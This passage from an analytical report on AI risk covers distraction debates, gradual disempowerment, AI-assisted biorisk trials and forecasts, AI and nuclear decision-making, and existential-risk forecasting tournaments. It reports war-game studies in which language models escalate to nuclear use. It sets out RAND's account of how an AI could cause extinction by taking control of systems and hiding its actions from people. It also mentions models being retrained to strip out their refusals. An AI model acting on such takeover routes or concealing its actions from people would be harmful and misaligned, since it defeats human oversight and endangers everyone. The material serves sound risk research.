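The best test of the distraction argument is an experiment on public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online studies from 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risk. Others read five about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

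Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. On a five-point scale, the existential headlines added about a quarter of a point to participants' belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how much those ratings differed from the control group's.

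| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| They are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be large (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 is clearly significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the critics, just misses the usual threshold, and it did not recur in Study 3, which was larger. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect in Study 3 between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 is unlikely. Participants also consistently thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

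Hoes does not seem to have wanted this result. She called the existential fear "sci-fi doom" in her announcement of the findings, which is quoted in the forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*.

The experiment has two important limits. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, so they didn't have to choose between them. Hoes is suitably careful in a University of Zurich news release, where she says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

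### Hearings, money and press space

A parliamentary committee with one free afternoon or a foundation with a fixed budget does have to choose between present harms and extinction risk. There is much less evidence about such choices. *Big bang, low bar* notes that by late 2023 the extinction question had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. This shows that the subject gained attention, but not that it drew attention away from another. Swoboda and colleagues cite findings from 2023 that Google searches about AI ethics had held steady or grown, and that organizations working on it were still receiving money.

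Steady interest in present harms doesn't show whether they compete with extinction risk for attention, because that interest might have grown faster without alarm about extinction. Suppose funders spend $80 million on present harms and $20 million on extinction risk. Alarm about extinction then brings in another $100 million, of which $20 million goes to present harms. Spending on present harms has risen to $100 million, but its share has fallen from 80% to 50%. This could be read as distraction from present harms or as added support for them, depending on whether one looks at shares or totals. Settling the question requires an estimate of what funders would have spent on present harms without the alarm, and nobody has made one.

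The British government, for example, did choose between priorities in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This shifted attention away from present harms, but mainly toward crime and national security rather than extinction risk. The institute later helped run the largest experiments on AI and political persuasion.

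Attention to present harms may even increase attention to extinction risk. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications groups, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure for AI regulation. They find that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about its effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If that is right, campaigners who care most about extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

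### How smaller harms could add up

The second question is whether present harms could help cause an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI might cause one. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, enormous event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative catastrophe begins with smaller disruptions that weaken society over the years, until some shock causes a collapse from which people never recover. She compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

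She illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. One path through it, in which the main damage is to trust, has five steps:

1. Fake media and personalized propaganda become so common that people no longer know which sources to believe, and constant surveillance makes them distrust their governments.
2. Weakened governments fail to deal with other problems. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and politicians can't agree on the taxes to support those who lost them.
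3. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents at once, and financial markets crash.
4. False stories deepen the divisions and get in the way of restoring order. Countries are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.
5. Civilization collapses and does not recover.

The scenario shows how one failure could make the next one worse. It is less useful for judging how much the slow decline contributes, because a blackout across three continents would also be a disaster for a healthy society.

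*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes the more modest claim that such AI could be a "risk factor". The term comes from Toby Ord, who uses it for anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers. Similarly, misinformation might never endanger humanity by itself but could still make a pandemic harder to stop.

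A small change in a society's ability to respond to shocks can greatly change its long-run risk. Suppose a severe shock has a 2% chance of happening each year, and governments fail to contain one such shock in a hundred. The chance of an uncontained shock within 50 years is then about 1%. If distrust raises the failure rate to one in twenty, that chance rises to nearly 5%, even though shocks are no more common.

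Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several such factors. Polarized parties may be unable to pass laws against long-term dangers, and an AI arms race could use up money and attention while encouraging developers to neglect safety. They suspect that tension between states matters most, because it could worsen five of the six sources of existential risk they consider. AI surveillance affects only one, a repressive regime that nobody can remove. They offer no probabilities and call these comparisons highly uncertain. They wrote before ChatGPT's release, so their evidence on misinformation mostly concerns the algorithms that choose what people see on social media.

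### Which steps have evidence

Researchers studied part of the path through lost trust during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020, Sahil Loomba and colleagues showed false posts about the vaccines to 3,000 people in Britain and 3,000 in the United States. The share who said they would definitely get vaccinated fell by about 6 percentage points compared with people who saw accurate information. Like the Facebook research by Jennifer Allen and her co-authors, this study measured intentions, not how many people went unvaccinated as a result.

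Trust also seems to matter for the wider response. In a 2022 paper in *The Lancet*, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries and found fewer COVID-19 infections where people trusted their government and one another. If trust caused the difference, raising trust in government to Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 13% of infections, and raising trust between people to Denmark's level would have prevented about 40%. Countries with more trust also differ from others in many other ways, so the true effects could be much smaller.

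It is harder to show that AI caused the distrust. For three months around the 2020 American election, researchers replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The change had no measurable effect on how polarized these users were, and they saw more material from untrustworthy sources. In a smaller experiment on X in 2024, showing about 1,250 people more or fewer hostile political posts for ten days shifted their feelings about the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Ranking can therefore affect hostility, but probably not by much in a few months.

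Even the well-supported steps involve harms far smaller than a global catastrophe. Researchers at Brown University and their partners estimated that vaccinating every American adult would have prevented about 319,000 deaths between January 2021 and April 2022. That is about 0.1% of the US population, and misinformation explains only some of the refusals. Refusals could do more harm with a deadlier disease, though it might also frighten people into taking precautions they refused in 2021.

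Nobody has comparable evidence that a failed response would cause civilization to collapse, or that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a crisis in one place quickly reaches others, as COVID-19 did. This explains well how a collapse could spread, but not why survivors could not rebuild. The same connections also carried vaccines and money to countries that needed them.

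### Losing influence without a collapse

Permanent disempowerment would avoid that difficulty, because people would have nothing to rebuild. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose its influence bit by bit while the economy kept growing. Unlike the sudden takeovers that worry Yudkowsky and Soares, this would not require any AI system to rebel.

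The argument starts from why institutions serve people at all. Some of the reasons are formal, such as elections and the freedom to buy from a competitor. Others come from dependence. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so people can put pressure on them by refusing to cooperate. If AI did nearly all the work, a strike would cost an employer very little. A government funded by taxes on automated companies would have less reason to fear its citizens, who might still vote but would have little money or expertise to influence anyone with. Each step could look sensible at the time, because a company that kept slower human staff would lose customers. People's loss of influence would also spread, since those who gained economic power could use it to shape politics and culture.

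The closest existing case is the oil state. Some political scientists think that governments with large oil revenues listen less to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Others dispute this. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who studied countries over long periods, reported in 2011 that oil did not generally make them less democratic. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them afterwards. If AI works the same way, much may depend on the laws a country has in place before automation goes far.

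*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests how ordinary chatbot use might contribute. Teams of people and AI assistants will probably compete with unaided people before fully independent AI agents do. If the people on these teams let an assistant's values replace their own, and the teams win because they are faster, important work will gradually reflect less of what people want. Relying on an assistant is not in itself a sign that someone has adopted its values, since people defer to doctors and accountants without giving up their own aims.

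The main weakness of these slow scenarios is that they include almost no resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would correct them. Past changes of this kind provoked resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI in different ways, which makes a permanent worldwide loss of human influence less likely.

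This is a strong objection to treating the outcome as inevitable, but a weaker reason to be confident that people would win. The machine-breakers did not stop the factories, and the writers had leverage because studios still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that leverage to disappear, and think AI-assisted security forces could contain a revolt. Jedlička thinks conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could itself cause some of the worst disruption.

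### Can any harm be called existential?

Someone could connect almost any harm to the end of civilization with enough intermediate steps. For example, a biased hiring program makes people resentful, resentment weakens democracy, a weak democracy mishandles a crisis, and so on. If such a chain were enough to make a harm "existential," the word would no longer distinguish some harms from others.

Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications, and a strict definition excludes most of them. The definition of disempowerment that Sienicki and Sienicki use requires a permanent loss, whereas people who suspect a hiring program of bias can sue, publish the evidence or replace the program. The definition is still open to argument, because deciding which kinds of influence matter, and whose, is partly a moral judgement.

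Estimating the probability of each step tests a path more strictly than describing it does. If a path has five steps and each has a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole path has a probability of about 3%. If each has a 10% chance, the probability is 1 in 100,000. The path could sound believable in either case. The same is true of sudden takeover, but Carlsmith put a probability on each of his premises, and nobody has yet done this for the steps of the accumulative path.

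Harms such as discrimination and fraud deserve attention whether or not they could contribute to extinction. Linking them to extinction may even weaken the case for dealing with them, if people who find the link far-fetched dismiss the harms as well.

### What would settle the two questions

To test whether the two compete for attention, researchers could repeat the headline experiment but have participants divide a fixed sum between different AI risks. The most useful participants would be legislators' aides, editors and people who award research grants. Researchers could also count hearings, grants and news stories about present harms before and after the extinction statement of May 2023, and compare countries where the statement was covered heavily with those where it was not. A drop only in the countries with heavy coverage would be the evidence critics now lack that extinction warnings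 draw attention away from present harms.

To test whether present harms could raise extinction risk by eroding trust, researchers need records of what people did, not only of what they intended to do. In the next large epidemic, they could compare people's exposure to AI-made or AI-promoted falsehoods with their vaccination records. Kasirzadeh also wants computer simulations of how disruptions build on each other, but the results will depend on assumptions about recovery that are currently guesses.

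*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists three priorities that Kulveit and colleagues set for gradual disempowerment: distinguishing helpful uses of AI from those that displace human influence, finding the point beyond which that influence is critically weakened, and measuring which remedies work. Political scientists already compare what most citizens want with the laws that pass. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis would gain support if the gap between the two grew fastest in the most automated countries, and lose some otherwise.

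People find out whether such a loss is permanent only when they try to reverse it, but they could try on a small scale while reversing it is still easy. A hospital or a tax office could hand its decisions back to human staff for a week each year to see whether they still know how to make them.

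## How AI could raise the risk of pandemics and nuclear war

Even if no AI system escapes human control, AI could worsen the other two dangers by helping someone make a pathogen or by making nuclear war more likely. Biosecurity experts think that sufficiently capable models could raise the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic about fivefold, although the largest laboratory trial so far found that AI gave beginners little help. There is no comparable estimate for nuclear war, and most experiments on how AI might affect that risk are games played by chatbots.

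### Counting the same deaths twice

Suppose engineered pathogens have a 3% chance of causing a global catastrophe this century without AI and a 5% chance with it. The two percentage points that AI adds could be listed under either biology or AI. A ranking counts them twice if it lists 5% under biology and another 2% under AI, and omits them if it keeps biology at 3%, based on past experience, and lists only loss of control under AI.

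A simple way to avoid counting deaths twice is to list each one under its direct cause, and then state how much of that risk depends on AI. This still doesn't show where to spend money. If an attacker needs both a chatbot's advice and synthetic DNA, blocking either one stops the attack, so adding the benefits of the two safeguards would also count the same lives twice.

### What experts expect AI to do to the risk of epidemics

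Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how their estimates would change if AI reached certain abilities. The table gives the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. The last column converts each answer to a ten-year risk, assuming the annual risk stays constant.

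| Assumption | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and DNA orders | 0.4% | 4% |

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers therefore imply that the risk is now about 1.5% a year.

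There is some reason to doubt this. After o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked a panel of 77 forecasters about a very similar event, and their median forecast was again 0.3%. The panel may not have heard about the test, or the test may have seemed weaker evidence of real danger than the experts had assumed once a model had passed it.

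The 0.4% figure doesn't describe the present either. It applies only if the most advanced models stay private, developers stop users from tricking models into giving dangerous answers, and major economies require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Companies already publish capable models that anyone can download and retrain to remove the refusals, and the new American screening policy covers only researchers with federal funding.

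An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is 8,000 times smaller than a global catastrophe. If AI mainly helped amateurs copy known diseases, it could make such epidemics five times as likely but barely change the risk of extinction. It could raise that risk more if it helped experts design something much worse than any known disease.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks, between June and August 2025, to work alone on five tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic,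 Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This small difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks, and at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

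Sceptics can point out that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the view that people learn laboratory skills by watching others. Participants who used AI more also did no better at growing cells, the task with enough successes to compare. During the trial, participants with AI came to think less of the models, while those without it increasingly thought it would have helped them.

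But nine successes are too few to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is also worrying that five beginners finished the core tasks with no help beyond the internet. A real attacker would face more obstacles, because the beginners had a fully equipped laboratory and the trial split the work into separate and partly simplified tasks. But an attacker could also take longer than eight weeks.

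The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not enable ordinary students to do the work of virologists. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, and nobody has published a comparable trial with them.

Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed. After they learned the real results, their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change is reasonable because unaided beginners were never the main source of the danger.

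### Skilled users and human misuse

People with some training may gain more from AI because they can ask better questions and recognize wrong answers. Anthropic reported in 2026 that biologists with doctorates wrote better plans for a hypothetical biological attack with its models than with the internet alone, although assessors found none of the plans fully workable. In June it said that its Claude Mythos 5 model could significantly help well-resourced attackers without safeguards, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. These are a developer's findings about its own products, and they concern written plans. There appears to be no public trial of how much AI helps trained biologists in the laboratory.

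In 2023 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink argued that chatbots could let more people cause harm, whereas specialized biological design tools could increase the worst harm that skilled people can do. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* mentions Google DeepMind's AlphaFold and AlphaGenome, which help scientists understand proteins and DNA. Such tools are valuable for medicine. Because a promising design may still fail in living cells, they are most useful to people who already have a laboratory. States and insiders have caused the most serious past incidents, so the help these tools could give skilled people is a better reason for concern than the performance of beginners.

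Attempts at misuse are hard to count because harmful and legitimate research can look alike. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help with research that could have made the chikungunya virus more harmful. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*, the company acknowledged that such research could also lead to better vaccines. The Straits Times adds that some researchers tried to hide the purpose of their work, which is more suspicious but doesn't prove they meant harm.

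In September 2026, Stuart Russell ranked human misuse of AI above loss of control as a risk for the next year or two. Prothom Alo gives an AI-enabled terrorist attack as an example of such misuse. This ordering makes sense because a terrorist needs only a useful tool, whereas an AI system acting against humanity would have to plan and carry out the whole attack. Russell also worries that later AI systems could hack into early-warning systems to make people start a nuclear war.

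### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

No government is known to have given AI the power to launch nuclear weapons, so the more immediate concern is how AI could affect the information and advice that leaders receive before they decide whether to launch. A 2022 American military strategy calls for a network that uses AI to sort incoming data for commanders. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command and communications into that network.

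Other countries publish less, so *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) also draws on technical journals and media and industry reports. It reports signs of AI in Chinese early-warning radars, in the maintenance and planning of American nuclear forces, and in the factories that make Indian missiles. These uses carry very different risks, since a program that predicts when a bomber needs a new part is unlikely to start a war, but one that identifies incoming missiles could.

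AI could make war less likely by improving early warning and preventing false alarms, a benefit listed by the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. But the effect also depends on how people respond to the alarms that remain. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm once every 1,000 days and the chance of a real attack is 0.1% a year. An alarm then has about a 0.3% chance of being real. If AI makes false alarms ten times rarer, that chance rises to only about 2.7%. But an officer who sees a false alarm every 27 years instead of every three may be much more inclined to believe it. The risk of war from false alarms falls only if the chance that someone acts on each one rises less than tenfold.

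People tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that commanders under pressure might receive a computer-generated list of responses that omits more creative ways out of a crisis. Even a leader who rejected every option on the list could then miss the best one.

AI could also change how much time leaders have to make decisions in a crisis. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) suggests that some automation could give them more time, but warns that the need to fight at machine speed could cause unintended escalation. Faster analysis gives leaders more time only if the other side's weapons and decisions don't speed up too.

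Forged evidence could also raise the risk of nuclear war. According to the Irregular Warfare Center, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated within hours of Indian strikes on 10 May 2025. The fighting ended without nuclear use, and governments can check such recordings against their own intelligence. A forgery would be more dangerous if communications had failed, or if an angry public believed it and demanded a response. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that AI disinformation could make it harder for rivals to calm a crisis, though better warning and communication tools might offset or even reverse this effect.

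The most far-reaching possibility is that AI could help a country find its opponent's hidden nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence relies on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a state could attack its opponent's weapons with much less fear of retaliation if it knew where they were. Fear of such an attack might push the opponent to fire first in a crisis, even if the AI worked less well than either side believed.

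RAND, an American research organization, studied six ways AI could lead to a major war and concluded that they were unlikely to do so directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages attacks, and human oversight provides another check. This reasoning fits the past, but it is less reassuring if AI weakens those restraints, for instance by exposing the weapons on which deterrence depends.

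### What chatbots do in war games

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all the models escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a game. The same paper reports much less escalation after two simple changes to the set-up, so the behaviour depends partly on how people use the models. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), models were often more aggressive than human experts in an imagined crisis over Taiwan.

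Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides chose their moves at the same time, from options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, both sides used nuclear signals such as alerts. Actual use was less common, but still frequent:

| Model | Share of its games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | All-out nuclear attacks |
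|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | One, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | Two, both through the game's accident rule |

GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in only 17% of its games without a deadline but in all of its games with one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when losing. However, the study included only 21 games, and deadlines appeared only in certain scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the story. A model also faces no real consequences in a game and may treat it as fiction.

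A much larger test produced milder results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models for advice on 76 crises, with real countries in the leading role. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% and 23% of their answers. Gemini, the model most likely to recommend actual use, did so in 1.9% of its answers. This rate is low partly because each question asked for a single decision. If a model had a 1.9% chance of choosing nuclear use at each of 15 independent decisions, it would do so at least once in about a quarter of games, which is still well below Payne's rates.

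The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times with the options reordered, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. They also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. That study used a game that makes a strike attractive, since only one side has nuclear weapons and using them wins. Even so, a model is not a reliable adviser on nuclear war if its recommendation depends on the language it reasons in.

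These studies give good reason not to let a chatbot make nuclear decisions, but no government proposes to do that. They are of little use for estimating how AI changes the annual risk of war, because they do not test whether human leaders would follow a chatbot's advice.

### Promises to keep people in control

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their statements. In May 2026 the United States promised at a treaty conference to keep a human involved "in all cases" in informing and carrying out the president's decisions. Russia told the same conference that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces.

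China's position has become less clear. In 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden jointly affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A Chinese white paper in November 2025 referred instead to human control over "all relevant weapons systems". Saalman sees this as a return to broader language. The new wording might still include nuclear weapons, but it commits China to less.

States have not agreed on how to define these promises, and as of July 2026 the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to put them into practice. Checking compliance would also be difficult because inspectors, who can count missiles, can't see from outside what a computer program does. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command. Ballawar (2026) considers it significant for the disarmament debate in *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age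 of AI*. Resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

Human control helps only if the person has time and reason to disagree with the machine. Stanislav Petrov knew in 1983 that ground radars had not confirmed the satellite alarm. An officer who received a single high-confidence AI summary of all the sensor data might not notice such a conflict. Kimball proposes technical barriers to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation, along with regular reports and independent audits. Showing officers the raw satellite and radar warnings separately would be a simpler safeguard.

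### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 a RAND team asked whether AI could cause human extinction if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). The team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then examined three possible routes to extinction.

| Route | What AI would have to do | RAND's judgement |
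|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Cause the launch of the world's warheads | Cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive |
| Engineered pathogens | Spread almost invariably fatal diseases worldwide, then reach the people who had isolated themselves | A plausible extinction threat |
| Climate change | Secretly organize production of several hundred million tonnes of gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide | Could make the whole Earth uninhabitable |

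To cause human extinction in any of these ways, an AI system would have to adopt extinction as an aim, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident, but that using them to kill everyone would be immensely difficult. According to the Los Angeles Times, the report says that strict safeguards in command systems prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons "at present", although giving AI a role in the decision chain could change that.

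AI might make nuclear war more likely, but it would not make existing warheads more capable of killing everyone. It could increase both the chance of an attack with pathogens and the chance that such an attack would leave no survivors, even on remote islands.

RAND asks only about extinction, so a war that killed a billion people would not count, nor would permanent disempowerment. The team also could not examine methods nobody has thought of. Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety. Most of these measures would help whether or not AI was involved.

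### AI for vaccines, detection and verification

AI could also reduce both dangers. It could give earlier warning of an epidemic by spotting unusual patterns in hospital records or in genetic material from sewage. If cases double every five days, a warning 25 days earlier would come when there are about one thirty-second as many. Health officials would still have to act on the warning, and false alarms would make them less willing to do so.

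Much of the delay in getting a vaccine to the public comes after the design stage. Moderna and American government scientists designed their COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators did not authorize it until December. Testing and manufacturing took most of that time. AI that designs better vaccines would be useful, especially against unfamiliar pathogens, but it would save more lives in an emergency if it also shortened trials or helped factories start production sooner.

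Saalman cites Chinese researchers who think AI could help monitor disarmament and argue that better reconnaissance would give leaders more reliable information about rivals they don't trust. But software that finds missile launchers for an inspector could also find them for an attacker. The software's effect on the risk of war depends partly on whether the countries involved have agreed to the monitoring.

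### What would settle the size of the multiplier

In biology, the obvious step is to repeat the trial by Hong and colleagues with current models and more people. If 5% of beginners succeed without AI, researchers would need roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 10% with AI. They would need only about 50 per group to detect a rise to 25%. A trial of the original size would probably detect a large improvement in AI's usefulness but miss a moderate one.

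If AI raised the success rate in a laboratory trial from 5% to 25%, the median forecaster surveyed by Parry and colleagues would put the yearly risk of a large outbreak at 0.7%, roughly double the original estimate. The risk would rise much less than the success rate because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid detection. A 25% success rate would be a serious surprise, since the forecasters expected only 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030. Testing trained biologists with harmless organisms would provide more information about the people most likely to be dangerous.

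The most useful experiment on nuclear risk would put military officers, not chatbots, in charge of a simulated crisis. Researchers could randomly assign an AI adviser to some teams, give every team the same false alarm, and compare how many teams with and without the adviser recommended a launch. They could also vary how often the AI had been right earlier in the exercise, to see when officers stopped questioning it. Armed forces already run crisis exercises, so they could add such a test without revealing how their real warning systems work.

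## What forecasters expect by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and how far to trust them

In the largest forecasting study of these dangers, both experts and superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2030, but that AI was more likely to cause human extinction by 2100. They disagreed much more about the size of the risks. Their estimates for extinction by 2100 differed about sevenfold for nuclear weapons, eightfold for AI and a hundredfold for engineered pathogens, and nothing since has shown which group is closer to the truth.

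### Toby Ord's odds

The most quoted estimates are still Ord's from 2020. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 from all natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

These were one philosopher's judgements, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size could reverse the order of AI and engineered pandemics, but nuclear war would still rank well below both.

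In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reassessed the main dangers without publishing new odds. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen since 2020 and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while developments in AI and biology were mixed.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and existential risk in general. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organizers then merged groups of superforecasters with groups of experts, and finally each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts during the tournament, and could win money for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved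 other people's.

It is hard to pay forecasters for accuracy when nobody will know the answer until 2100. For dates after 2030, the organizers instead rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes it for subjects where feedback on accuracy comes too slowly to be useful. Its drawback is that it also rewards people for predicting the group's mistakes.

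The table gives each group's median. The AI figures come from Hadshar's write-up with the organizers, and the nuclear figures come from a companion post by the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Cause and group | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Extinction by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
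| AI, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 8% | 0.02% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | – | – | 0.8% | – | – | 0.01% |
| Engineered pathogens, biology experts | – | – | 3% | – | – | 1% |

The expert rows come from different, rather small groups of about 30 people for AI, 13 for nuclear weapons and 7 for pathogens. Nuclear specialists and experts from other fields both gave a median of 8% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, which suggests that the specialists weren't exaggerating the danger they study.

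The pathogen figures are the weakest. The organizers kept those questions out of the team discussions because discussing how a disease could kill everyone might produce ideas that someone could misuse. Participants instead answered them in surveys before and after the tournament, and according to Williams, only seven of the 14 biology experts completed the second one. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) accepts that the tournament could be wrong but treats it as the "gold standard" for estimating biological catastrophes, which is generous given how few experts completed the second survey.

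### Nuclear war leads at first

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was 50 times as likely as an AI catastrophe by 2030, but less than twice as likely by 2100. Converting their medians into annual hazards shows why the gap shrinks, though only roughly, because the median forecaster for one date may not be the median forecaster for another.

| Annual hazard of a catastrophe | Late 2022 to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
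|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| AI, AI experts | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |

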